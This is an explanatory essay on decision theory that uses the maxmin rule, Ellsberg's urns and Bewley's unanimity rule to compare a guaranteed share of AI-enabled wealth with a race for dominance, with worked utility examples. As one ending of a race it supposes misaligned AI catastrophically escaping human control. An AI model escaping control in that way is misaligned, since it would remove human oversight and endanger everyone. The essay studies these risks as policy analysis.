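# Choosing between a guaranteed share of AI-enabled abundance and a race for dominance under the maxmin rule

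## The choice between a secure share and a race whose odds are unknown

Nation-states and companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can race for a decisive lead, which would give the winner power over everyone else, or they can agree to divide the wealth that AI creates. The race has the larger prize, but nobody knows the odds. A loser might end up at the winner's mercy, and haste might produce an AI system that nobody controls. One argument for dividing the wealth uses the maxmin rule, which the decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. The rule is for a decision maker who does not know the odds. She rates each option by its average value under the least favourable odds that she cannot rule out, and picks the option with the highest rating. Under this rule, a modest but secure share of the wealth can rate higher than a race for all of it.

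The argument is a reconstruction that combines Eric Drexler's picture of the stakes with decision theory's treatment of unknown odds. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, argues from uncertainty but does not use the maxmin rule. The theorists who developed the rule were not writing about AI.

### A thousandfold gain, and who might divide it

Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* starts with two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. (He uses "Paretotopian" for futures that leave almost everyone better off than today and almost no one worse off.) Suppose each holds half, and the stock then grows by 50 per cent, which is a lot by the standards of ordinary economic growth. Both can now gain, but the temptation to grab is still strong. An actor who takes 90 per cent of the new total almost triples its holdings,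 while the other drops to less than a third of what it had.

If the stock grows a thousandfold, an equal split leaves each actor with 1,000 times its present holdings. An actor that takes 90 per cent ends up with 1,800 times its present holdings, and the one left with a tenth still has 200 times. Drexler argues that the gap between an equal split and a 90 per cent share, though enormous in dollars, is small in value from where the actors stand today, because extra wealth matters less to those who already have plenty. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care a lot about doubling it, he suggests, and much less about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. In a 2018 talk he said that "the difference between taking everything versus having a reasonable share is not very large".

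Drexler's argument requires that the actors face, in effect, a single decision about the whole thousandfold gain. If they divide the growth a year at a time, each round looks more like the 50 per cent case, or like the 3.5 per cent a year the world economy is used to, and grabbing for more remains attractive. He also concedes that the value some actors place on power over others "remains problematic", since growth cannot give everyone more of it.

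The actors Drexler has in mind range from individuals and corporations to nation-states. Nation-states come first here, because they have territory and armed forces to lose, and companies come second. Drexler's May 2025 essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, deals with the choices of great powers. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a contest between two firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The fit is loose, because a company can ruin or absorb another but cannot conquer it militarily, and a company that accepts a share relies on some government to protect the deal.

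For any chooser, racing can end in dominance, conquest or loss of control. In dominance, the chooser wins with its AI under control and gains decisive power over its rivals. In conquest, a rival wins and subordinates the chooser. In loss of control, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) catastrophically escapes human control, whoever built it. The alternative to racing is a guaranteed share, which gives the chooser part of the wealth that AI makes possible and security from attack, no matter how a race would have gone.

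### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urns

A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but does know the chances. Decision theorists call this risk. When the chooser cannot settle on the chances, they call it ambiguity, a usage that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, asked his readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion, so it may contain any number of red ones from 0 to 100. A player names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people would rather draw from the 50–50 urn whether the bet is on red or on black. No single set of odds can account for both choices. A player who avoids the undisclosed urn when betting on red seems to think that it holds fewer than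 50 red balls, and by the same reasoning she seems to think that it holds fewer than 50 black ones. Both cannot be true, because the urn holds 100 balls.

His other example needs only one urn, with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The remaining 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportion.

| Bet, paying $100 | Winning balls out of 90 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | one third |
| Black | 0 to 60 | anything from zero to two thirds |
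| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | anything from one third to certainty |
| Black or yellow | 60 | two thirds |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on black-or-yellow than on red-or-yellow. Both times, they choose the bet whose odds they know. Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, but experiments have since confirmed the pattern, according to *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a handbook survey by Machina and Siniscalchi (2013).

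In decision theory, a "state" is a full description of how things might turn out (not a nation-state), and a prior is one assignment of probabilities to the states. In the urn example, the states are the colours that the player might draw. The 60 balls allow 61 possible mixes, from no black balls to 60, and each mix yields one prior. The priors that a chooser cannot rule out form her prior set.

Under the worst prior for the bet on black, the urn has no black balls and the bet cannot win. The bet on red has a one-third chance of winning under every prior. Somebody who compares the bets by their worst priors therefore picks red, as most people do. Comparing worst *outcomes* would not favor either bet, because both may pay nothing. Ellsberg used this fact to show that his respondents were doing something subtler than fearing the worst outcome.

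Machina and Siniscalchi point out that economists misread Frank Knight when they trace the distinction to his 1921 separation of "risk" from "uncertainty", as they often do. Knight thought that people without objective odds would still form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability. The typical answers about the urns contradict this view.

Ambiguity, as Ellsberg described it, does not require total ignorance, which is rare in real decisions. People who imagine that they have drawn two red and two black balls from the undisclosed urn are only slightly less reluctant to bet on it. Ambiguity depends on the quality of the information behind an estimate. Ellsberg looked for it where evidence is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and where different people's expectations vary widely. His examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar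 opponent, both of which are involved in an AI race.

### Why nobody can be confident of winning

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, also from May 2025, Drexler argues that the odds of the race are unknown. His first reason is that research paths are hard to predict. Experts disagree even about what current systems can do, and new algorithms have cut the computing power that models need, which makes forecasts based on chip counts less reliable. Robotics and autonomous vehicles arrived later than people expected, while protein folding and theorem proving went better than expected. Drexler adds that AI is doing more of the work of AI research. He expects this to speed up progress and make its direction harder to predict, partly because cheap experiments encourage researchers to try new designs instead of refining old ones.

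The odds are also hard to judge because rivals conceal what they know. Drexler gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that came to light in 2023 after years of undetected access to critical American infrastructure, during which American officials believed their systems were secure. Secrecy at home adds to the uncertainty, because policy analysts cannot see everything their own side has learned or check the classified claims that reach them. Companies face a similar problem because the models their rivals have released differ from those they keep in-house. In a variant of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide new capabilities for a fixed time. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break a mutual slowdown.

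Drexler's last point is that the uncertainty can change unpredictably. A breakthrough in surveillance might suddenly reveal what a rival has, or a new AI capability might raise questions that nobody has thought to ask. A government therefore cannot plan on the uncertainty either ending by some date or persisting.

Even a known technical lead would not determine who wins, because technologies behave unpredictably in war. Drexler cites tanks, machine guns and poison gas in the First World War and small drones in recent conflicts. He also sees danger in one side becoming sure of winning, because the side that believed it was losing might treat defeat as a threat to its existence and resort to extreme measures. He describes one such measure, a nuclear burst at high altitude off a rival's coast. Its electromagnetic pulse would wreck unprotected electronics, including data centres, hundreds of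 kilometres inland without directly harming people. A government might gamble that its adversary would respond in kind rather than escalate.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, also found "deep technical uncertainty" to be a central theme in their interviews with senior national security leaders. It was deep enough to allow incompatible pictures of the future security landscape. OpenAI is a competitor in the race, and interviews show people's opinions rather than the actual odds. Still, wide disagreement among informed people is one of Ellsberg's signs of ambiguity.

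Drexler concludes that no actor today can have high, justifiable confidence in winning. The maxmin argument requires a stronger claim, that a government cannot defend one estimate of its chances, such as 40 per cent, against others, such as 20 or 70. A government that could defend 40 per cent would still lack confidence in winning, but it would face risk rather than ambiguity. It could weight the outcomes by their probabilities and race if the prize were big enough. Drexler's points about hidden knowledge and shifting uncertainty support the stronger claim because they concern how reliable any estimate is. His catalogue of technical surprises supports it less directly, because a forecaster can allow for surprises and still arrive at an estimate.

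He thinks nobody can say who will reach which capability first, but that advanced AI will sooner or later vastly expand what people can design and produce. If he is right, it is easier to foresee the wealth to be shared than to foresee who would win a race for it.

### The argument, premise by premise

In plain words, the argument runs as follows.

1. The chooser cannot fix the odds of the race. Several priors fit the evidence, and nothing tells her which one to use.
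2. The race may end in conquest or in loss of control.
3. The share is secure: the chooser receives it in every state.
4. The chooser ranks her options by their worst priors.
5. So the share is the better option.

The conclusion follows only if at least one prior that the chooser cannot rule out makes the bad endings likely enough to pull the race's average value below that of the share. The mere possibility of ruin is not enough, because a prior that gives ruin one chance in a billion hardly lowers the value of racing.

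Drexler holds the first premise, at least in its weaker form. He holds only part of the second, because the danger in these essays is mostly conflict between rivals, up to global destruction, and the reconstruction adds misaligned AI. On the third, he believes a secure division could exist, given verification and defensive weapons that nobody has yet put in place. He is forecasting what governments might build, whereas the premise assumes the share is already available. A country that accepted a share would also still be in danger if its rival kept racing, because loss of control harms people whoever built the AI.

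The fourth premise comes from decision theory alone, and Ellsberg would have accepted only part of it. He described a cautious person who considers both the worst reasonable expectation and her best estimate, giving the worst more weight the less she trusts the estimate. He wrote that choosing by the worst expectation alone would mean ignoring judgments for which there is evidence.

Drexler reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his talk, he reasons that seizing everything adds little value if it succeeds and that trying to do so provokes conflict, so the attempt has a negative return on balance. This is ordinary averaging, which requires at least rough odds. An official who puts her country's chances of a clean victory at 95 per cent can accept everything he says about abundance and still deny that the return is negative. Under the maxmin rule, her favourable estimate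 would not be enough, because she would also have to show that the unfavourable estimates are unreasonable.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race depends on the risk of disaster. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and once the leading firm's capabilities outrun it, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint can both be equilibria, and at high levels only restraint is. The firms in the model know exactly how the hazard grows as capabilities pull ahead of safety. If the first premise is true, actual companies and governments do not know this and cannot tell which of these situations they are in.

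Ambiguity can also count against the share. Ellsberg expected cautious people to favour familiar courses of action over new ones because they feel they know the odds of what they already do, though he warned that they may be deceiving themselves. Governments already compete over AI, but none has lived under a worldwide agreement to divide its proceeds, so a cautious minister could well see the agreement as the more uncertain choice.

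The conclusion therefore depends on the prior set, the payoffs and how secure the guarantee is. A government might race under the same rule if it has good grounds to exclude every prior on which it probably loses, or if it wants power over its rivals for its own sake and sees a modest share as little better than defeat. If a rival can later take the share back, the share is also a gamble, and the government has to compare the two options, each under its own worst prior.

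## How the maxmin rule compares a certain outcome with an uncertain one

The maxmin rule ranks options by their lowest expected utility under any credible prior. (Utility is a score for how good an outcome is to the chooser, and expected utility is the average score, weighted by the probabilities in the prior.) A guaranteed share has the same expected utility under every prior, but the race's expected utility varies, so a single credible prior can be enough to rank the race below the share. This follows in a few lines from the theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, once the states are defined.

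### States that describe what each act would lead to

An act is a function from states to outcomes, and racing and accepting the share are two such acts. The probabilities that a prior assigns to the states do not depend on which act is chosen. This assumption seems to fit an AI race badly, because racing may itself make a catastrophe more likely.

Comparing acts state by state can mislead when the choice of act affects which state comes about. Suppose a government is sure that it would beat its rivals, and it lists two states, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". If the catastrophe comes, everything is lost whether or not the government raced. If it does not come, the government gets dominance by racing and only a modest share by holding back. Racing seems right whatever the probabilities, because it is never worse and sometimes better, but this reasoning ignores the effect of racing on whether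 the catastrophe comes. A student would make the same mistake if he decided not to revise for an exam because he would prefer a free evening whether he passed or failed.

The remedy is to define each state by the outcome each act would produce. One state is then "catastrophe if we race, safety if we accept the share", and another is "safety either way". The government's choice determines which of a state's outcomes occurs, but it doesn't change how probable the states are. Someone who thinks racing is dangerous gives the first state a high probability, and the argument for racing that seemed unanswerable no longer holds.

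With a secure share, three states are enough.

| State | If the chooser races | If the chooser accepts the share |
|---|---|---|
| AI would stay under control and the chooser would win | Dominance | Guaranteed share |
| AI would stay under control and a rival would win | Conquest | Guaranteed share |
| AI would escape control in a race | Loss of control | Guaranteed share |

The last column has the same entry in every row, which makes the share a constant act. If accepting the share could also end badly, perhaps because a rival raced on alone, the table would need more rows, such as "loss of control whatever the chooser does", and the share would also be a gamble.

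### The formula and the six axioms behind it

Under the maxmin rule, each act f receives the rating

J(f) = the minimum, over all priors P in C, of the expected utility of f under P,

where C is the prior set.

Gilboa and Schmeidler started from a person's preferences among acts and asked what conditions those preferences must meet for the formula to describe them. They found six conditions, or axioms, which also appear in a working-paper version of the article, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986). Several of the axioms refer to mixing two acts, which means using a chance device with known odds, such as a fair coin, to determine which act's outcome the chooser receives.

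1. *Weak order.* She can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive: if f is at least as good as g, and g is at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h.
2. *Certainty-independence.* If she prefers f to g, she still does after mixing both, in the same proportions, with the same constant act. If she prefers f to g after such a mixing, she also preferred it before.
3. *Continuity.* If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
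4. *Monotonicity.* If the outcome of f is at least as good as that of g in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
5. *Uncertainty aversion.* If she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.
6. *Non-degeneracy.* She is not indifferent between all acts.

Preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when they match the ranking given by J for some utility function and some closed, convex prior set. Convexity means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, so a chooser who cannot rule out a 20 per cent or a 60 per cent chance of winning cannot rule out 40 per cent either. Adding non-degeneracy makes the prior set unique. The utility scale is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary.

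Weak order requires the chooser to rank every function from states to outcomes, even acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to dominance exactly where racing would lead to loss of control. If she ranks dominance above the share, and the share above loss of control, continuity requires her to prefer some gamble with known odds over the share, where the gamble nearly always leads to dominance and very rarely to loss of control. The theorem therefore does not cover someone who would refuse that gamble at any odds because she regards extinction as infinitely bad.

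### Hedging, and why certainty is special

Gilboa and Schmeidler regarded four of the axioms as common ground among decision theorists. The distinctive ones are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Instead of certainty-independence, standard expected-utility theory assumes a stronger condition, that mixing each of two acts with *any* third act leaves their ranking unchanged.

Ellsberg's urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion shows what is wrong with the stronger condition. A player who knows nothing else about the urn may well be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back, her chance of winning is exactly one half, however many red balls the urn contains, because the coin is equally likely to pick the colour of the drawn ball or the other one. Mixing the two ambiguous bets therefore gives a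 bet with known odds, while mixing the bet on red with itself just gives the bet on red, which is still ambiguous. It seems reasonable to prefer the coin toss, but the stronger condition forbids this, because it requires a player who is indifferent between red and black to stay indifferent when each is mixed with red.

The coin toss is a hedge because one bet pays when the other does not. Uncertainty aversion is a preference for such hedges. A constant act gives the same outcome in every state, so it cannot hedge against a bad result in one of them. The certainty-independence axiom therefore covers only mixtures with constant acts. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture these mixtures more easily, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences when faced with one.

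Because of certainty-independence, a government cannot improve on both racing and the guaranteed share by tossing a coin to choose between them. The coin toss rates exactly halfway between the two, which is worse than the better option.

*Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) describes an uncertainty-averse chooser as one who likes to smooth utility across states because this leaves her less exposed to doubts about their probabilities. The paper also derives the maxmin formula without assuming any chance devices. Acts lead directly to prizes, and it measures utility by finding equally spaced steps between prizes. This removes one worry about applying the rule to a race, since governments are not offered a coin toss between dominance and conquest. However, the prizes must come from a continuous range, as sums of money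 do, and the three endings of a race are a poor match for that.

The formula accounts for the typical answers about the urns. If winning $100 has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, either bet on the 50–50 urn rates 0.5. If the player is confident that the undisclosed urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls, the worst prior for a bet on red has 40 red balls and the worst prior for a bet on black has 60. Both bets therefore rate 0.4, and she avoids the undisclosed urn whichever colour she is betting on. The rule can produce this pattern because the player may use a different prior to rate each act.

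The worst priors also explain why most people prefer betting on black-or-yellow to betting on red-or-yellow with the 90-ball urn. The rule values black-or-yellow at two thirds but red-or-yellow at only one third, its value under the prior with no yellow balls.

### One unfavourable prior is enough

Let v be the utility of the guaranteed share. The share is worth v in every state, so its expected utility is v under every prior, and its rating is v. The race's rating is its lowest expected utility under any prior in C. The chooser therefore prefers the share exactly when the race's expected utility is below v under at least one prior in C, and prefers the race only if its expected utility is above v under every prior in C. If the race's lowest expected utility is exactly v, the chooser is indifferent.

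The number of favourable priors makes no difference under the maxmin rule. If a government consulted a hundred forecasters and racing came out ahead on ninety-nine of their estimates, it would still have to take the guaranteed share unless it could rule out the hundredth. Adding priors to the set can lower the rating of the race but never that of the share, so the fewer priors a government can rule out, the better the share looks by comparison. For the rule to favour the race, the government would need evidence that excludes the unfavourable priors, not just more support for the favourable ones.

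This reasoning depends on the share being a constant act, which has the same value under every prior. Suppose instead that the share were worth 0.5 under one prior and 0.2 under another, while the race were worth 0.3 under the first and 0.9 under the second. The share would do better under the first prior, but the maxmin rule would rate the race higher because its minimum is 0.3 and the share's is 0.2.

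A numerical example makes the rule easier to compare with its rivals. Let dominance have utility 1, the share 0.5, conquest 0.2 and loss of control 0. These figures are only illustrative, since people disagree about how much better dominance would be than a modest share. Suppose the government can narrow the probability of loss of control in a race to between 1 and 30 per cent, and its probability of winning, if the AI stays under control, to between 30 and 80 per cent. It cannot rule out any combination within those ranges. Write q for the probability of loss of control and w for the probability of winning if control holds. Then

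expected utility of racing = (1 − q) × [w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.2].

Loss of control adds nothing to the expected utility because its utility is zero. At the pessimistic end of both ranges, the AI stays under control with probability 0.7. If it does, the government wins 30 per cent of the time and loses 70 per cent, for an average utility of 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44. Multiplying by 0.7 gives an expected utility of 0.308.

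| Loss of control (q) | Winning if control holds (w) | Expected utility of racing | Better option under this prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.832 | Race |
| 30% | 80% | 0.588 | Race |
| 15.5% (midpoint) | 55% (midpoint) | 0.541 | Race |
| 1% | 30% | 0.436 | Share |
| 30% | 30% | 0.308 | Share |

The maxmin rule values the race at 0.308 and the guaranteed share at 0.5, so a government following it takes the share. Even the worst prior gives the government a 21 per cent chance of dominance, alongside a 49 per cent chance of conquest and a 30 per cent chance of loss of control, so the rule does not treat ruin as certain.

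With these utilities, doubts about winning matter more than doubts about control. If the government could fix the risk of losing control at 1 per cent, a 30 per cent chance of winning would still lower the expected utility of racing to 0.436. If it could instead be sure of an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing would be better than the share even at a 30 per cent risk of losing control.

### What a Bayesian, Bewley and Wald would choose

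A Bayesian chooser maximises expected utility under a single prior, so in the theorem's terms her prior set has one member. If she uses the midpoints of the two ranges, the race has an expected utility of 0.541 and she chooses it.

She might protest that she has no particular reason to believe the midpoints. If she instead spreads her belief evenly over each range and treats the two quantities as independent, the average is again 0.541, because the formula multiplies a term that depends only on q by a term that depends only on w. Averaging over all the priors gives her a single prior under which she still races, so it makes her no more cautious. Her choice is also fragile, because she would take the share if she kept the 55 per cent chance of winning but put the risk of losing control at 22 per cent. A defender of the maxmin rule can fairly object that a decision of this size should not depend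 on a few percentage points that nobody knows how to justify.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different rule, the unanimity rule, in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), which he first circulated in 1986. Under this rule, a chooser prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in her set. If neither act is better under every prior, she does not rank them. She still has to choose, so Bewley assumes inertia, meaning that she stays with the status quo unless the alternative is better under every prior. He says that inertia is compatible with rationality but does not follow from it.

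In the example, the share is worth 0.5 and the race is worth between 0.308 and 0.832, depending on the prior, so a government following Bewley's rule cannot rank them. It keeps a share it has already secured, or continues racing if it has already started, because the alternative looks worse under some priors. Since governments already compete over AI, Bewley's rule gives them much less reason to stop than the maxmin rule does, even with the same priors and utilities.

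Bewley argues that people who follow the maxmin rule would be very likely to buy insurance, whereas two people who follow his own rule might not insure each other even if their starting positions were very unequal. An agreement to share the wealth from AI is in effect mutual insurance against losing the race. Two racing governments that follow the maxmin rule might sign it, while two that follow Bewley's rule might each wait for proof that signing was better.

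The typical choices between bets on Ellsberg's urns fit maxmin preferences, which counts somewhat in favour of the maxmin rule. Bewley concedes that his own theory leaves those choices undetermined, so they neither support nor contradict it. In favour of his theory, he points to people who demand more to insure someone else against an uncertain loss than the person at risk will pay. Both points are about how people behave, so they do not settle what a government ought to do when its priors conflict.

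In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a more cautious rule for experimenters who have no prior, which is to choose the procedure whose greatest possible loss is smallest. Applied to the three states of the race, Wald's rule compares only the worst outcomes, which are 0 for the race and 0.5 for the share, so it selects the share. The maxmin rule gives the same answer for the same reason if the prior set is vacuous, meaning that it contains every possible prior, including one under which loss of control is certain. A government that followed Wald's rule would refuse to race even if it knew that the risk of ruin was one in a billion. With a narrower prior set, a maxmin chooser would accept a risk that small if the rest of the gamble was good enough.

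Gilboa and Schmeidler saw their axioms as a foundation for Wald's rule in statistics, with C as the set of distributions that might have produced the data. They distinguish Wald's rule from Leonard Savage's minimax regret, which measures how far each act falls short of the best act in each state and picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. Minimax regret yields a tie in the example, because the largest shortfall is 0.5 for both acts. The government falls short by that amount if it takes the share when it would have won the race, or if it races and the result is a loss of control.

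### The condition that turns unanimity into maxmin

Bewley's rule and the maxmin rule both use a set of priors and a utility scale. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) sets out the conditions for getting from one rule to the other. It gives the chooser two sets of preferences. A preference is objectively rational if she can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. Objective preferences may be incomplete, because the evidence does not settle every comparison, but subjective preferences must be complete because she must eventually choose.

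Two conditions connect the decision-maker's objective and subjective preferences. Under *Consistency*, she subjectively prefers whatever she objectively prefers. Under *Caution*, if an uncertain act is not objectively at least as good as a constant act, then the constant act is subjectively at least as good as the uncertain one. Gilboa and colleagues proved that, given standard axioms for each set of preferences, both conditions hold exactly when the same priors and utilities generate both sets, the objective preferences by unanimity and the subjective ones by the maxmin rule. They did not have to assume uncertainty aversion for the subjective preferences, because it follows from Caution.

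A slightly stronger condition, *Default to Certainty*, requires the constant act to be strictly better whenever the uncertain act fails the objective test. With this condition, the maxmin rule still follows even if we assume only that the subjective preferences are complete, transitive and continuous.

In the AI case, Caution means that the government should regard the secure share as at least as good as the race unless it can show that the race is at least as good as the share. It cannot show this, because under some priors the race is worth only 0.308. This one principle is nearly the whole argument for the share, so it is a good place for an opponent to object. The disagreement among the priors establishes only that neither option is provably better. A bolder government could adopt the reverse principle and race unless the share is provably at least as good. It would then judge the race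 by the most favorable prior, which values it at 0.832, and reject the share.

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that Caution is far more demanding than Consistency, and they attribute the maxmin rule's extremity to Caution. A chooser who accepts Consistency but not Caution may base her subjective preferences on only some of the priors the evidence allows, or even on just one. In the example, suppose a government considered only priors with a 1 to 20 per cent risk of losing control and a 60 to 80 per cent chance of winning if control holds. The lowest value of the race would then be 0.544, and the government would race while still applying the maxmin rule to those priors.

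The 1989 theorem cannot show that this government has chosen the wrong priors. The theorem's set of priors describes someone's preferences and, as Gilboa and colleagues point out, need not match any set of probabilities that the evidence supplies. The argument for the guaranteed share needs a set based on evidence. The objective preferences in the 2010 paper come closer to this, because they rest on what the chooser could prove to others. Even there, according to the paper, what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, much like a statistician's choice of significance level.

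## What dominance, a modest share and ruin are worth

The maxmin rule needs utilities as well as priors, and a modest share can look generous or paltry depending on the chooser's utilities. The break-even probability, written p*, summarizes their effect. It is the chance of winning at which racing and accepting the share have the same expected utility.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a race ends in dominance with probability p and otherwise in ruin, which covers both conquest and loss of control. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, racing is worth p × u(dominance) + (1 − p) × u(ruin). Setting this equal to u(share) and solving for p gives

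p* = (u(share) − u(ruin)) / (u(dominance) − u(ruin)).

p* measures how far up the scale from ruin to dominance the share lies. A chooser whose chance of winning is above p* does better on average by racing. Ruin covers two endings, so u(ruin) is the average of their utilities, weighted by how likely each is if the chooser does not win.

Under logarithmic utility with base-10 logarithms, every tenfold increase in resources adds one point. If everything the rivals own today counts as 1, a thousandfold expansion brings the total to 1,000, so dominance has a utility of 3. A share of one tenth is 100, which has a utility of 2. If ruin leaves the chooser with 0.01, its utility is −2. Dominance is then five points above ruin and the share is four points above it, so p* is 0.8.

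Linear utility, by contrast, gives every extra unit of resources the same value, however much the chooser already has.

| Share of the expanded total | Resources | p* with logarithmic utility | p* with linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 500 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| A tenth | 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A hundredth | 10 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

Someone with linear utility would give up a guaranteed tenth for any chance of the whole better than about one in ten. With logarithmic utility, they would want a four-in-five chance.

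The thousandfold expansion raises p* most for small shares. If resources grew by only 50 per cent and ruin stayed at 0.01, logarithmic utility would still give a p* of 0.86 for half the total, because moving from ruin to an equal split provides most of the utility gained by moving from ruin to dominance. For a tenth, p* would drop to 0.54, and for a hundredth to 0.08. The case against racing therefore hardly depends on abundance when two rivals can agree on equal halves, but it does when a government is offered a very small share.

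### Diminishing utility and ambiguity

A chooser might take the share because extra wealth means less and less to her, which raises p*. She might also take it because she does not trust her estimate of the odds, in which case the maxmin rule lowers the chance of winning that she compares with p*. Both reasons lead to the same choice, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Ambiguity aversion changes the choice only when p* lies between the chooser's best single estimate of her chance of winning and the lowest chance she cannot rule out. If the best estimate is below p*, a Bayesian and a maxmin chooser both take the share, and if even the lowest chance is above p*, both race.

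Take a government whose best estimate is 70 per cent and which cannot rule out 40 per cent.

| Offer and utility | p* | Bayesian choice | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth, logarithmic | 0.8 | Share | Share |
| A hundredth, logarithmic | 0.6 | Race | Share |
| A tenth, linear | 0.1 | Race | Race |

The government's beliefs are the same in every row, but its attitude to ambiguity matters only in the middle one. It also mattered in the earlier numerical example, where a Bayesian raced and a maxmin chooser did not.

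### Drexler's payoff table

*Coercive Cooperation* has a stylised table of payoffs for two great powers. Each receives 95 if both cooperate. If one achieves domination, it receives 100 and the loser receives −100. If both pursue domination, Drexler writes "±100?", with the question mark marking uncertainty about who would win.

If the race is a gamble between 100 and −100, the break-even probability p* is (95 + 100) / (100 + 100), or 0.975. An official who gave her country a 95 per cent chance of victory would value the race at 90, less than the 95 from settling. If she accepted these payoffs she would therefore settle, as would almost any Bayesian. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no actor can have high, justifiable confidence in winning. With p* at 0.975, that is enough to favour settling, so Drexler's conclusion follows from his numbers without the maxmin rule.

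The maxmin rule starts to matter if the share is worth less. If it is worth 20 instead of 95, p* falls to (20 + 100) / 200, or 0.6. A confident government's best estimate could then exceed p*, and its choice would depend on how it treated the less favourable priors.

On the logarithmic scale used above, a payoff of 20 corresponds to a hundredth of the expanded total and a payoff of 95 to three-quarters of it, which two rivals cannot both have. An equal split would score about 88. So Drexler's 95 is right only if extra wealth loses value faster than the logarithmic scale implies, or if the gap between ruin and dominance is much wider than a factor of 100,000.

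He thinks logarithmic utility understates the effect, because it values doubling a windfall as highly as doubling a present income. In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he infers that utility functions that ignore a person's starting position are unreliable across very large differences in wealth.

From today's position, this correction favours the share, but it also creates a difficulty that Drexler does not discuss. A country that had lived on its half for a generation would see that gaining the other half would double its present wealth, and might again be tempted to race for it. The maxmin calculation uses one fixed utility scale, so it describes a single decision made from the chooser's current position.

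### How fast extra wealth loses its value

Economists measure the curvature of utility with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. Above 1, utility has a ceiling, however high consumption rises.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) used this family of functions to calculate how large a one-off risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for AI that raised economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. This choice has the same structure as the race, with life without AI in place of the share, AI-driven growth in place of dominance and extinction in place of ruin, so the largest acceptable risk equals 1 − p*. That risk is 35 per cent with a coefficient just above 1, 4.9 per cent with a coefficient of 2 and 1.9 per cent with a coefficient of 3. Even if AI delivered infinite consumption at once, the last two figures would rise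 only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent, because growth of 10 per cent a year would soon bring people near the ceiling anyway.

Longer lives are the exception, because extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk at a coefficient of 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. This is a stronger reason to want AI than to want dominance, since one country can use a cure without depriving another of it. A government that accepted a share might also get the longer lives, in which case they would add to the value of both options.

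Jones also offers a way to put a figure on ruin. Using American estimates, he values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, this makes death as bad as living on a four-hundredth of present consumption. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) values a healthy year less highly, at two points on a natural-logarithm scale, which makes losing it as bad as living on about a seventh of present income. For a chooser who holds half of today's resources, p* for a tenth of the expanded total is 0.83 with Jones's figure and 0.76 with the lower one. The 0.8 in the table therefore does not depend much on the choice of 0.01, as long as ruin is no worse than the deaths of the people now alive. That condition leaves out the later generations that extinction would also prevent.

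Curvature matters much more. With a coefficient of 2 and Jones's value of life, a guaranteed 1 percent of the expanded total gives a p* of 0.993, so a government with that utility function should refuse to race even with a 99 percent chance of winning.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach still more cautious results. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to adopt an AI that would bring 30 per cent growth if it is aligned with human interests and immediate extinction if it is not. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner tolerates an extinction risk of up to 45 per cent if utility is logarithmic, about 0.28 per cent at a coefficient of 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent at 2. At 0.7, where utility has no ceiling, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner favour coefficients above 1 because most estimates from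 individual behaviour fall there.

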